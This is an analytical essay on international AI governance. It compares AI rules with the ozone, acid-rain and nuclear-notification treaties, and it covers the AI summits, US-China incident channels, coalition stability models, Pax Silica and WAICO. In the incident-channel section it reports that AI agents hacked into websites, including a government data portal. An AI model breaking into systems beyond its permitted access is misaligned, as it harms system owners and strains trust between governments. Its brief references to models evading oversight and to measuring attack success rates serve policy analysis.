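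The parties to the Vienna Convention promised to take "appropriate measures", cooperate on research and share data, but the treaty included neither remedy. In a separate resolution, the conference asked the UN Environment Programme to continue the negotiations, with the aim of adopting a protocol in 1987.

### What changed between Vienna and Montreal

Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The report caused considerable alarm, but scientists were still arguing about the cause of the loss when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so the discovery can't fully explain why they signed.

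Industry had also changed its position. In 1986 DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced its support for international limits. The company thought it could develop substitutes if regulation created a market for them. American companies expected their own government to regulate CFCs anyway, and preferred rules that also applied to their European competitors. Within the Community, West Germany began to favour strict controls, which left Britain and France more isolated.

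Negotiators also found a better quantity to limit. The Protocol covered each country's production and its consumption, which they defined as

consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. The negotiators weighted each chemical by how much ozone it could destroy, so a tonne of CFC-11 counted as 1 and a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8. Suppose a country used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, a weighted total of 140. To cut this by 20%, or 28, it could give up 28 tonnes of CFC-11, 35 tonnes of CFC-113, or some of each. Banning spray cans, taxing CFCs and limiting factory output were now different ways to meet the same target.

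AI lacks most of the conditions that made this possible. The closest equivalent to tonnes of CFCs is probably the computing power used to train a model. Governments can measure it, and the EU's AI Act uses it to help decide which models face extra duties. But models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Nobody has a weight, like the 0.8 for CFC-113, for comparing a model's help with a cyberattack to its help with a biological weapon.

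AI is closer to CFCs in the number of producers, since only a handful of companies build the most capable models. But anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy them indefinitely, while a buyer of CFCs could not use them to make more. The lack of substitutes is an even bigger problem. Refrigerators can use a different coolant, but a model that helps defenders find flaws in software uses the same ability that attackers want.

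### Setting the result and leaving the means open

Governments can still let each party choose its own means, as the Protocol does. Standards writers make a similar distinction between design standards and performance standards. A design standard might require a fire door to be made of oak five centimetres thick, while a performance standard would require it to hold back a fire for 30 minutes, whatever its material. World trade rules require governments to prefer performance requirements where appropriate, partly because design requirements can shut out foreign products that work just as well.

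A standard could require that no more than one in 1,000 attempts to get a model to help with a biological weapon succeed. One developer might meet it by removing the relevant material from the training data, while another might filter the model's answers. Governments that favoured different methods could therefore accept the same standard.

A limit on a model's failure rate would be harder to check than a requirement to install a filter, which an inspector can confirm fairly easily. A model with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 attempts without a failure. Testers would have to make about 3,000 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. Even then, they would learn only about the kinds of attempt they had made, and real attackers keep inventing new ones.

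Real agreements on AI leave more open than this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how they would stay below them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they couldn't reduce its risks enough. Each company could choose its own thresholds, whereas the Montreal Protocol set limits on CFCs for its parties. Some later codes even let a company sign only part of them.

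### Measuring danger in the same way

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU also signed a statement of intent to make the AI safety work of their publicly backed research institutes compatible. This led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

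In the network's first joint test, American, British and Singaporean experts measured the academic knowledge and multilingual abilities of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and checked whether it made things up when it was supposed to rely on a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of its attempts. An institute that scores single attempts will report a 10% success rate, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65%. Both measurements are right, but a regulator comparing them might think the institutes had tested different models.

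Singapore led a second exercise, in which institutes put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. The institutes also found that human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the language models used as automated graders. A third exercise, in 2025, dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks, but participants concentrated on how to run such tests rather than on the models' results.

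The institutes could reach these useful results without deciding what a government should do about a dangerous model. Because they left that question open, the network doesn't oblige anyone to act on its findings.

Its members also began to drop the word "safety". In 2025 the British institute replaced "safety" in its name with "security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The new name may have made it easier for the US government to stay in. But the network did not list the United States as a participant in its second and third exercises, so US membership may not mean much. It is unclear how much joint work the network was still doing by late 2026.

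### Declarations that almost anyone can sign

In November 2023, at the first AI safety summit, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also agreed to build policies based on risk, which might differ from country to country. Governments that wanted new laws could therefore sign alongside those that wanted voluntary guidance. This made the declaration an incompletely theorised agreement of the abstract kind, in which the parties accept a general principle without agreeing on what it requires in practice.

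The United States and China were among the signatories. One practical result of the summit was an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which governments commissioned under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The first full edition came out in January 2025. Like the network's tests, it gave governments shared evidence but did not require them to act on it.

Six months after Bletchley, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further in Seoul and promised to develop shared thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. They mentioned models that could evade human oversight or help non-state actors develop chemical or biological weapons. Computer Weekly's list of signatories does not include China.

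The ministers intended to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris, but no common threshold appears to have followed. The Paris statement of February 2025 dealt mainly with inclusive and sustainable AI. That September, more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, which suggests the Seoul promise had not produced any. The EU has set some thresholds of its own, but these determine which developers have extra duties rather than which risks are unacceptable.

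The Paris statement also drew opposing objections. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it, although it had about 60 signatories, including China. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. If these were the real reasons for refusing, neither a stricter nor a looser text would have satisfied both governments.

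More than 80 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It focused on the benefits of AI and wider access to them, its main initiatives were voluntary, and it contained no thresholds. Governments had lost China's support earlier in this series of summits, when they became more specific in Seoul. But the hosts had different priorities, and the American government changed in January 2025, so we can't attribute the pattern to the wording alone.

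A general declaration can also do some harm if people mistake it for progress on the rule. A minister who has signed one can tell voters that the government is dealing with the problem, which may reduce the pressure to do anything more demanding.

### Accepting each other's tests

Mutual recognition lets countries keep different rules without making companies repeat every test. In its limited form, each government accepts test results from the other's laboratories but still applies its own rules, so a laboratory in Singapore could test a product against European requirements. In its broader form, a government accepts a product because it meets the other country's rules. EU members generally do this for one another's goods where they have no common rule, but they share courts and institutions, unlike, for instance, the United States and China.

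The modest version is more realistic for governments that disagree about remedies, because they need to trust only each other's testers. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a testing body in a country that has an agreement with the EU may be allowed to carry out the outside assessments required for some high-risk systems. Governments have already gone further with related products. Singapore has agreements with Finland and Germany to recognise one another's cybersecurity labels for internet-connected consumer devices.

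Building this kind of trust takes time. In 1998, the United States and the European Community signed a mutual recognition agreement covering six sectors. The part on telecommunications equipment came into use within a few years, but the part on inspections of medicine factories wasn't fully operating for human medicines until 2019. Negotiating in pairs can also require too many agreements. Ten countries would need 45, so a single agreement among all ten would be much simpler.

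Companies can also look for a lenient laboratory. Suppose five recognised laboratories each have a 20% chance of missing a particular fault, and their mistakes are independent. A company whose model has that fault would have a 67% chance of getting it passed if it were willing to try all five. Governments could prevent this by making laboratories report every failed test to a shared register, though companies would probably object to revealing their failures.

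Mutual recognition is also no help to a government that doesn't want compulsory tests. If the United States required none, it couldn't offer to reduce European companies' testing costs in return for Europe accepting American results. Mutual recognition works best between governments that have already chosen fairly similar remedies.

### Warning each other when something goes wrong

A contact channel requires much less agreement. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention requiring states to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. They didn't adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

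The main AI danger that a channel could reduce is one government mistaking an accident for an attack. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not deliberate.

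An invented example shows what a call might achieve. Suppose American officials detect AI agents from China in a power company's network, and think there is a 20% chance that the Chinese government sent them to attack and an 80% chance that they got there by accident. Suppose also that the Chinese government would call to explain 90% of the time after an accident, and would call to falsely claim an accident 50% of the time after an attack. By Bayes' rule, a call would lower the probability of an attack from 20% to about 12%, while silence would raise it to about 56%.

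If the Chinese government would make the call equally often in both cases, the Americans would learn nothing from it. A channel is therefore more useful if the caller has to provide evidence that is hard to fake, such as records of what the agents did. But those records might reveal how a country's most advanced systems work, so the caller will be reluctant to share them. A channel can also make matters worse, because a government that doesn't call when it should looks guilty. China's defence minister declined to use such a channel in February 2023, when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

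#### From a promise to talk to the Shenzhen meeting

In May 2026 Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first talks in September as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

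The channel was not yet operating in mid-November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as something the US and China were still setting up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but The Straits Times also described the channel as unfinished. It quoted an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

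Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but neither government said what these would be, when they would be ready or how they would apply (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

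The Chinese account was more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Chinese officials did not mention guardrails or military decisions in that account.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
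| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Result of the Shenzhen meeting | Joint guardrails, to be worked out | More communication on safety risks |
| Military decisions | Humans should always be involved | Not in the official summary |
| Wider rules | Against "globalist regulation" | The UN should be the main channel |

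The two governments' September statements were nearly identical except in their name for AI, as the texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The White House had said that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and continued to use "artificial intelligence". The difference probably does little harm unless the two names come to cover different systems. For example, an error by a simple targeting program might count as an AI incident but not as a super intelligence incident.

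The difference over military decisions matters more. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's silence doesn't mean that Xi disagreed, since official summaries are selective and he had told Joe Biden in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is hard to hold a government to a promise that only the other side has described.

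Even Bessent's version is ambiguous. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle on its own would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommended. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

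A direct channel between the United States and China doesn't require either country to give up its preferred forum for governing AI. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. These positions are compatible if he objects mainly to rules from international bodies. China said in September that it wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, but that it was also willing to talk to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

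It also doesn't require them to stop competing. An American rule that restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips in other countries took effect on the day of the meeting. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. Other analysts didn't expect the scandal to prevent talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. But he thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

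### Which postponements led to firmer commitments

All these devices only postpone the argument about remedies. That would be a serious fault if the argument always came back unchanged, but in several cases it came back in a form that governments could settle.

The ozone agreements are the best example. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries moved the date forward to 1996. The Protocol had made this easier by requiring the parties to review the limits at least every four years in light of new scientific evidence. It also let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, as long as that majority included countries responsible for at least half of the parties' consumption. These changes bound every party without a new round of ratification. Governments that accepted fairly mild limits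 in 1987 therefore also accepted a way to tighten them.

Acid rain is a good precedent for common measurement. In 1979, European and North American governments signed a convention on air pollution that set no emission limits. They ran a shared monitoring programme in Europe that estimated how much sulphur crossed each border. In 1985, 21 governments agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, and in 1994 many of them accepted national ceilings based partly on how much acid the environment could absorb. The United Kingdom rejected the 1985 agreement but joined the 1994 one. Some governments were already on course to make the 1985 cuts, so it is hard to know how much the monitoring contributed.

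The notification convention of 1986 also preceded a firmer agreement, the 1994 convention on nuclear safety. But the 1994 convention relies mainly on general duties and reviews by other members, and governments might well have adopted it after Chernobyl without the earlier one. With mutual recognition, the rules normally come first, because governments cannot recognise each other's rules and tests until they have them.

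General declarations and framework treaties have the most mixed record. Governments agreed on a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and added binding targets for industrialised countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The United States never ratified the Protocol, and Canada later left it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. The climate negotiators had followed the ozone model, but nearly every industry depended on fossil fuels and couldn't easily replace them. In this respect, AI may be more like fossil fuels than like the chemicals that deplete ozone.

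So far, the AI summits have not led governments to firmer common commitments. The companies' promises in Seoul have had more effect. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which made part of the voluntary promise a legal duty. Legislators might have passed the law without the Seoul promises, but they could draw on frameworks that companies had already written.

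A deadline was evidently not enough, because the ministers in Seoul had one too. The difference may be that the Vienna conference assigned the UN Environment Programme to continue the negotiations, whereas each AI summit had a new host that could choose a new subject. The American and Chinese governments have at least kept returning to the same subject since May. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and a written definition of an incident would be a modest advance, since officials can't reliably report incidents they haven't defined.

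## What makes members comply, and others join or leave

Signing a general declaration requires almost nothing of a government. If an agreement requires it to spend money or give something up, the government also has to consider what it would gain by staying out while others did the work.

### Why a stable coalition may be small

Economists call an agreement internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. They first used these conditions to study price-fixing cartels, and in the early 1990s Scott Barrett and others applied them to environmental agreements. They found that without further incentives only two or three countries would typically join, according to Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*.

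Suppose ten governments could each run a programme of safety tests on AI models. Each programme costs its government 2.5 and gives all ten governments a benefit of 1 each, because models become safer everywhere. No government would run one alone, since it would pay 2.5 to get 1. The members of a coalition decide together whether to run their programmes.

| Members running a programme | Net payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
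|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – |

The coalition is stable at three members, even though all ten governments would do much better if everyone took part. If one of the three leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left gets nothing instead of 0.5. A fourth government would get 1.5 by joining but gets 3 by staying out, because the first three will carry on without it.

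A stronger shared diagnosis doesn't necessarily help. If the governments become more worried and each programme is now worth 1.3 to everyone, two members are enough to make the effort worthwhile, with a net payoff of 0.1 each. A third would get 1.4 by joining and 2.6 by staying out, so the stable coalition shrinks from three members to two. Greater concern made a stricter rule possible in the earlier bargaining example, but that rule needed everyone's consent, whereas here outsiders can benefit without agreeing to anything.

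The governments could try to make everyone indispensable by declaring that the agreement takes effect only if all ten join. Each would then be choosing between 7.5 and nothing. But if one refused, the other nine would still get 6.5 each by going ahead, so the one refusing has good reason to doubt that they would give that up.

The example assumes that the governments are identical, that outsiders get the full benefit and do nothing themselves, and that members keep their promises. It also assumes that a government thinking of leaving considers only what the remaining members would do next. If the governments differ, larger coalitions can form, though not always useful ones. Grabisch and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which large coalitions were stable only if they included countries that contributed little, so the extra members did not reduce emissions much further.

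Other models allow governments to look further ahead, or let a coalition grow step by step. In the model by Grabisch and colleagues, countries join or leave one at a time until none wants to switch. Charging countries to leave can produce a larger stable coalition in this model. In the example above, a fee of 1.5 would be just enough to keep a fourth member from leaving, but it would not persuade a fourth government to join.

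### What it takes to attract outsiders

A government that joins the coalition gives up 2.5 and gets back 1 from its own programme, a net loss of 1.5. Outsiders will join if members also receive an exclusive benefit worth more than 1.5, and will be indifferent if it is worth exactly 1.5. A penalty of the same size on outsiders would have the same effect.

A government that dislikes the remedy needs a larger benefit to join. If it puts the cost of the programme at 4 instead of 2.5, perhaps because it objects to compulsory testing, it needs a benefit of 3. Members can therefore recruit a government that disagrees with them about remedies, or even about the danger, if they control something it wants badly enough. They will also have to keep supplying that benefit, because a government that joined for it has no other reason to stay.

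### Access to a large market

For AI companies, the most valuable benefit of this kind is probably permission to sell in a large market. A government can write a standard into law, or give companies that follow it an easier way to show that they comply with the law, as the EU does with its harmonised standards. A company that thinks the EU exaggerates the risks of hiring software still has to meet the AI Act's requirements if it wants European customers.

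Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, calls the spread of EU rules through the EU's market the *Brussels effect*. Her 2020 book of that name gives five conditions for it. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be strict. The people or things the rules protect must be unable to move elsewhere easily, as is generally true of European consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper or easier to make one product for the whole world than separate versions.

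The last condition is the most doubtful for AI. Suppose a company would spend 10 to make its software meet EU rules everywhere, or 4 to do so only in Europe. If maintaining a second version costs another 8, the company saves money by following EU rules everywhere. If a second version costs only 3, it saves money by keeping two. A developer can often switch a feature off for users in one region at little cost, or not release it there. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would withhold its next models that handled both images and text from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty.

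Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution argued in 2022 that the AI Act's effect abroad would be real but limited. He expected it to be stronger for international online platforms and AI inside regulated products than for software built for employers or lenders in one country. Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued in 2024 that the EU's influence could work against its own aims, because other countries might copy the AI Act's product-safety approach, which they considered a poor way to protect fundamental rights.

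Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) argues that governments with large internal markets largely decide which regulations spread, because others will change their rules to keep access to those markets. Effective common rules are likely when the large powers agree, but when they disagree, each recruits allies for its own standard. For AI, disagreement would mean rival standards led by the United States, the EU and China, at least where each cares enough about its own remedy.

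In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli emphasised organisation more than market size. They studied international product standards, where ISO and the IEC are the obvious places to negotiate. From a survey of American and European companies, they concluded that Europeans had more influence partly because they heard about new proposals early through their national systems, which also helped them agree on a single position. American companies had less influence despite their very large home market, partly because their standards system was split among competing organisations.

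### When trade law favours an international standard

Trade law makes those committees more important. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. If a regulation follows such a standard and has a legitimate aim, such as safety, the WTO presumes that it doesn't create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although another government can try to prove otherwise.

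A government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aim, for example because of the country's climate or a fundamental technological problem. The EU could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is inappropriate for protecting job applicants, because it lets each organisation set its own limits. In 2002, however, Peru won a case against an EU rule that only one species of fish could be sold as sardines. An international standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifying word, such as "Pacific". The WTO's Appellate Body found that Peru had shown this standard to be suitable for the EU's aims, including protecting consumers from confusion.

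A standard written by a closed group may not count as an international standard under WTO rules. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected Mexico's claim that a "dolphin-safe" tuna label was one, because countries could join the agreement behind it only by invitation. An AI standard written by a club of allies, or by a consortium that chose its own members, could be rejected for the same reason.

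The WTO rule has other limits. It applies only once a government decides to regulate, so it requires nothing of a government that prefers voluntary guidance. The agreement covers goods, so it probably applies to a medical scanner that contains AI but not to a chatbot used over the internet. Governments can also invoke national security. And the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses a case can therefore often avoid a binding result by appealing.

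### Purchases and chips

Governments can also require their suppliers to meet a standard. Public purchases amount to roughly an eighth of GDP in the wealthy countries of the OECD, and a company that wants those contracts may meet the standard for all its customers. The contracts can also help with compliance, because the government can demand records, stop payment or sue a supplier that lied about its tests.

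Procurement suits coalitions whose members disagree about regulation, since a government can oppose new duties on business and still set standards for what it buys. In July 2025 Donald Trump, whose administration opposed strict AI regulation, ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A group of governments could agree to buy only models that had passed a common safety test. This would have less effect on developers that sell mostly to consumers, or whose models agencies feel they can't do without.

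Control of computer chips could give a coalition more leverage, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would use this control. The coalition would ban AI training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor training above 10²². Countries that joined could have access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that stayed out could face chip export controls and economic sanctions.

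Scher and colleagues expect such a coalition to attract nearly every other country, but they concede that the political will for it doesn't exist. Cutting off access to chips would also be much less effective if only one of the two countries did it, because a government that lost access to American chips could turn to Chinese ones, even if they were not as good.

A threat to cut off supplies can also lose its force, because governments that fear it have a reason to pay for their own supplies, and if they succeed, the threat no longer works on them. On 3 December 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. She was speaking in Paris, where eight large European companies had pledged to develop chips and computing capacity together, according to Hürriyet Daily News'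 *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

### What holds Pax Silica together

Two new groupings of governments give some idea of whether access can substitute for agreement. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to protect AI supply chains, including minerals, energy and chips. By summer 2026 it had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

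Pax Silica's members agree on a risk, but it is dependence on supply chains rather than the dangers discussed at AI safety summits. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, said that opponents were using supply chains for political coercion and that dependency had become "a leash". According to VOA, the State Department said the initiative aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", not to isolate any one country. But Helberg also wanted American-led systems to be the global default, which may worry governments that don't want to depend on foreign technology. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned *Global Times*, quotes a Euronews report that French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

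On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed on broad descriptions of the technologies and infrastructure they wanted to protect, and resolved to set up working groups. The State Department listed five proposed groups, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the declaration:

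- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security
- security and resilience

The text uses "super intelligence", the American government's preferred term, and a footnote explains that for some participants this means "artificial intelligence". Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported three days before the signing that EU countries objected to the term, to vague definitions and to possible limits on their freedom to regulate. The European Commission had signed the original Pax Silica declaration for the EU in June, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026), but it did not sign in San Francisco.

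A News reported that Helberg expected the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the following week. By early December, there appears to have been no public confirmation that any of them had signed. A late signature could easily go unreported, so this doesn't prove that they refused.

Access to chips may help explain which countries signed. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have given 18 allied countries nearly unrestricted access to advanced American chips and capped exports to most others. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Of the nine countries that signed with the United States in San Francisco, five (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) would have faced caps. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, which did not sign, were among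 the 18 and perhaps had less to gain by signing. But Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom were also among the 18 and did sign, so access to chips can't be the whole explanation.

The declaration doesn't promise anyone chips. Key4biz, an Italian technology site, notes that it is non-binding, provides no money and doesn't divide production capacity among the signatories. Members may hope that signing will help them when American officials decide on export licences, but the text gives them no right to better treatment. It also requires little of them, which probably made it easier to sign.

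The hardest disagreement is over what members should deny to China. The Netherlands belongs to Pax Silica. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that the country strongly opposes the MATCH Act, an American bill that would further restrict Chinese customers' access to chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. France also opposes the bill. Even if the Dutch and American governments agree that supply chains are a security risk, ASML would lose sales under the American remedy. The United States could offer compensation, like the side payments in the bargaining example, or threaten ASML's access to American parts and customers.

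In late November, the EU also launched a voluntary network with the members of a trans-Pacific trade agreement to warn one another of supply disruptions, as Hürriyet Daily News' *EU seeks closer trade ties with Trans-Pacific bloc* reports. The first meeting is planned for early 2027. The network may provide some of the information sharing that the EU could otherwise get from Pax Silica, but it can't replace American chips.

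### What the World AI Cooperation Organization offers

China's grouping has a more formal structure. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there. Besides China, the founding members include Brazil, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela. The agreement commits the organisation to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

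A month earlier, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) had compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other international bodies and agreements on AI in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. They scored each on its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, minus its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored 2, the same as a BRICS statement on AI, and the EU's AI Act scored −2. WAICO's design also let any sovereign state join, with no test of political values. No established international body had this combination, though a universal body with a development programme, such as the ITU, came fairly close.

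Guey and colleagues relied on Chinese statements of intent. WAICO had no published rules on who would fund it or make its decisions. Xinhua's reports on the signing describe its aims and location but not its budget, voting rules or start date. WAICO therefore existed on paper by July, but there is little public evidence that it had begun operating by early December.

Its members also seem to share the diagnosis that a few rich countries control AI and others are falling behind. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. For many members, though, sharing this diagnosis is nearly the same as wanting access to AI, since a government that believes its main problem is a lack of AI will naturally join an organisation that promises more of it.

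China has so far offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The offer is to developing countries in general, so a government doesn't appear to need WAICO membership to benefit. If China spread the places evenly over the G77's roughly 130 members, each would receive about eight a year. In terms of the stability model, this is a very small benefit, and outsiders can apparently get it too. Members may expect more valuable things later, such as cheap computing power or influence over standards.

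Kazakhstan is the clearest case of a government keeping its options open. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, June 2026) lists it as a Pax Silica member, and it signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Evidently neither the United States nor China made it choose. If either later ties its technology to exclusive membership, governments like Kazakhstan's will have to decide which they need more, and the current membership lists give little indication of what they would choose.

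Neither grouping has yet produced an AI safety standard. Either could still influence one, for example if its members agreed on a joint position before an ISO vote or bought only from companies that followed the standard.

### Why members leave

A state can also leave a coalition because its government has changed. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report the results of safety tests to the US government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The United States then refused to sign the Paris statement on AI and reversed its vote on autonomous weapons. A president could make all of these decisions without Congress, which is partly why the change was so fast.

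The administration still formed coalitions, but it had a different view of the main danger. In July 2025 Trump promised to win the AI race, and before the end of that year the administration founded Pax Silica, which Helberg later presented as part of that effort. A partner that had joined the United States to manage the dangers of advanced models was now being asked to help it stay ahead of China.

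A government's view of the risks can evidently also change within a single term, especially after serious incidents. By November 2026, with Trump still president, his administration was setting up the incident channel with China and, according to VOA, planned to discuss sharing ways of testing advanced models. A partner therefore shouldn't treat either position as permanent.

Money that members have already spent can make an agreement more durable. Suppose 2 of the 2.5 cost in the stability example goes on building a laboratory and training its staff. Once a government has paid for these, continuing costs it only 0.5 while its own programme returns 1, so it would carry on even if every other member left. Companies that have paid for certification may also oppose repeal, because they don't want competitors to avoid the same expense. These effects don't help sustain a promise not to do something,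 such as a limit on AI training, because a government can usually abandon restraint without wasting anything it has built.

### Agreeing in advance on when to stop

An agreement to limit AI development would need an exit plan, since most supporters of a limit don't want it to last forever. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Finke considers an agreement in which NATO members and China would cap the computing power used to train a model. He distinguishes conditions for relaxing the cap from conditions for one country's withdrawal. The treaties he surveys, on subjects such as nuclear weapons and climate change, mainly deal with withdrawal, and none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement.

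A fixed expiry date would be easy to verify, but developers could spend the final months preparing to train much larger models as soon as the cap lifted. Members could instead keep the cap until a council of experts declared development safe. This would tie the cap more closely to the risk, but governments may not want to let a council decide for them. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the cap, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

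He proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, so that members can respond if an outsider acquires enough chips to catch up with them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might prevent members from responding in time. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, as only 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had a notice period about as short or shorter.

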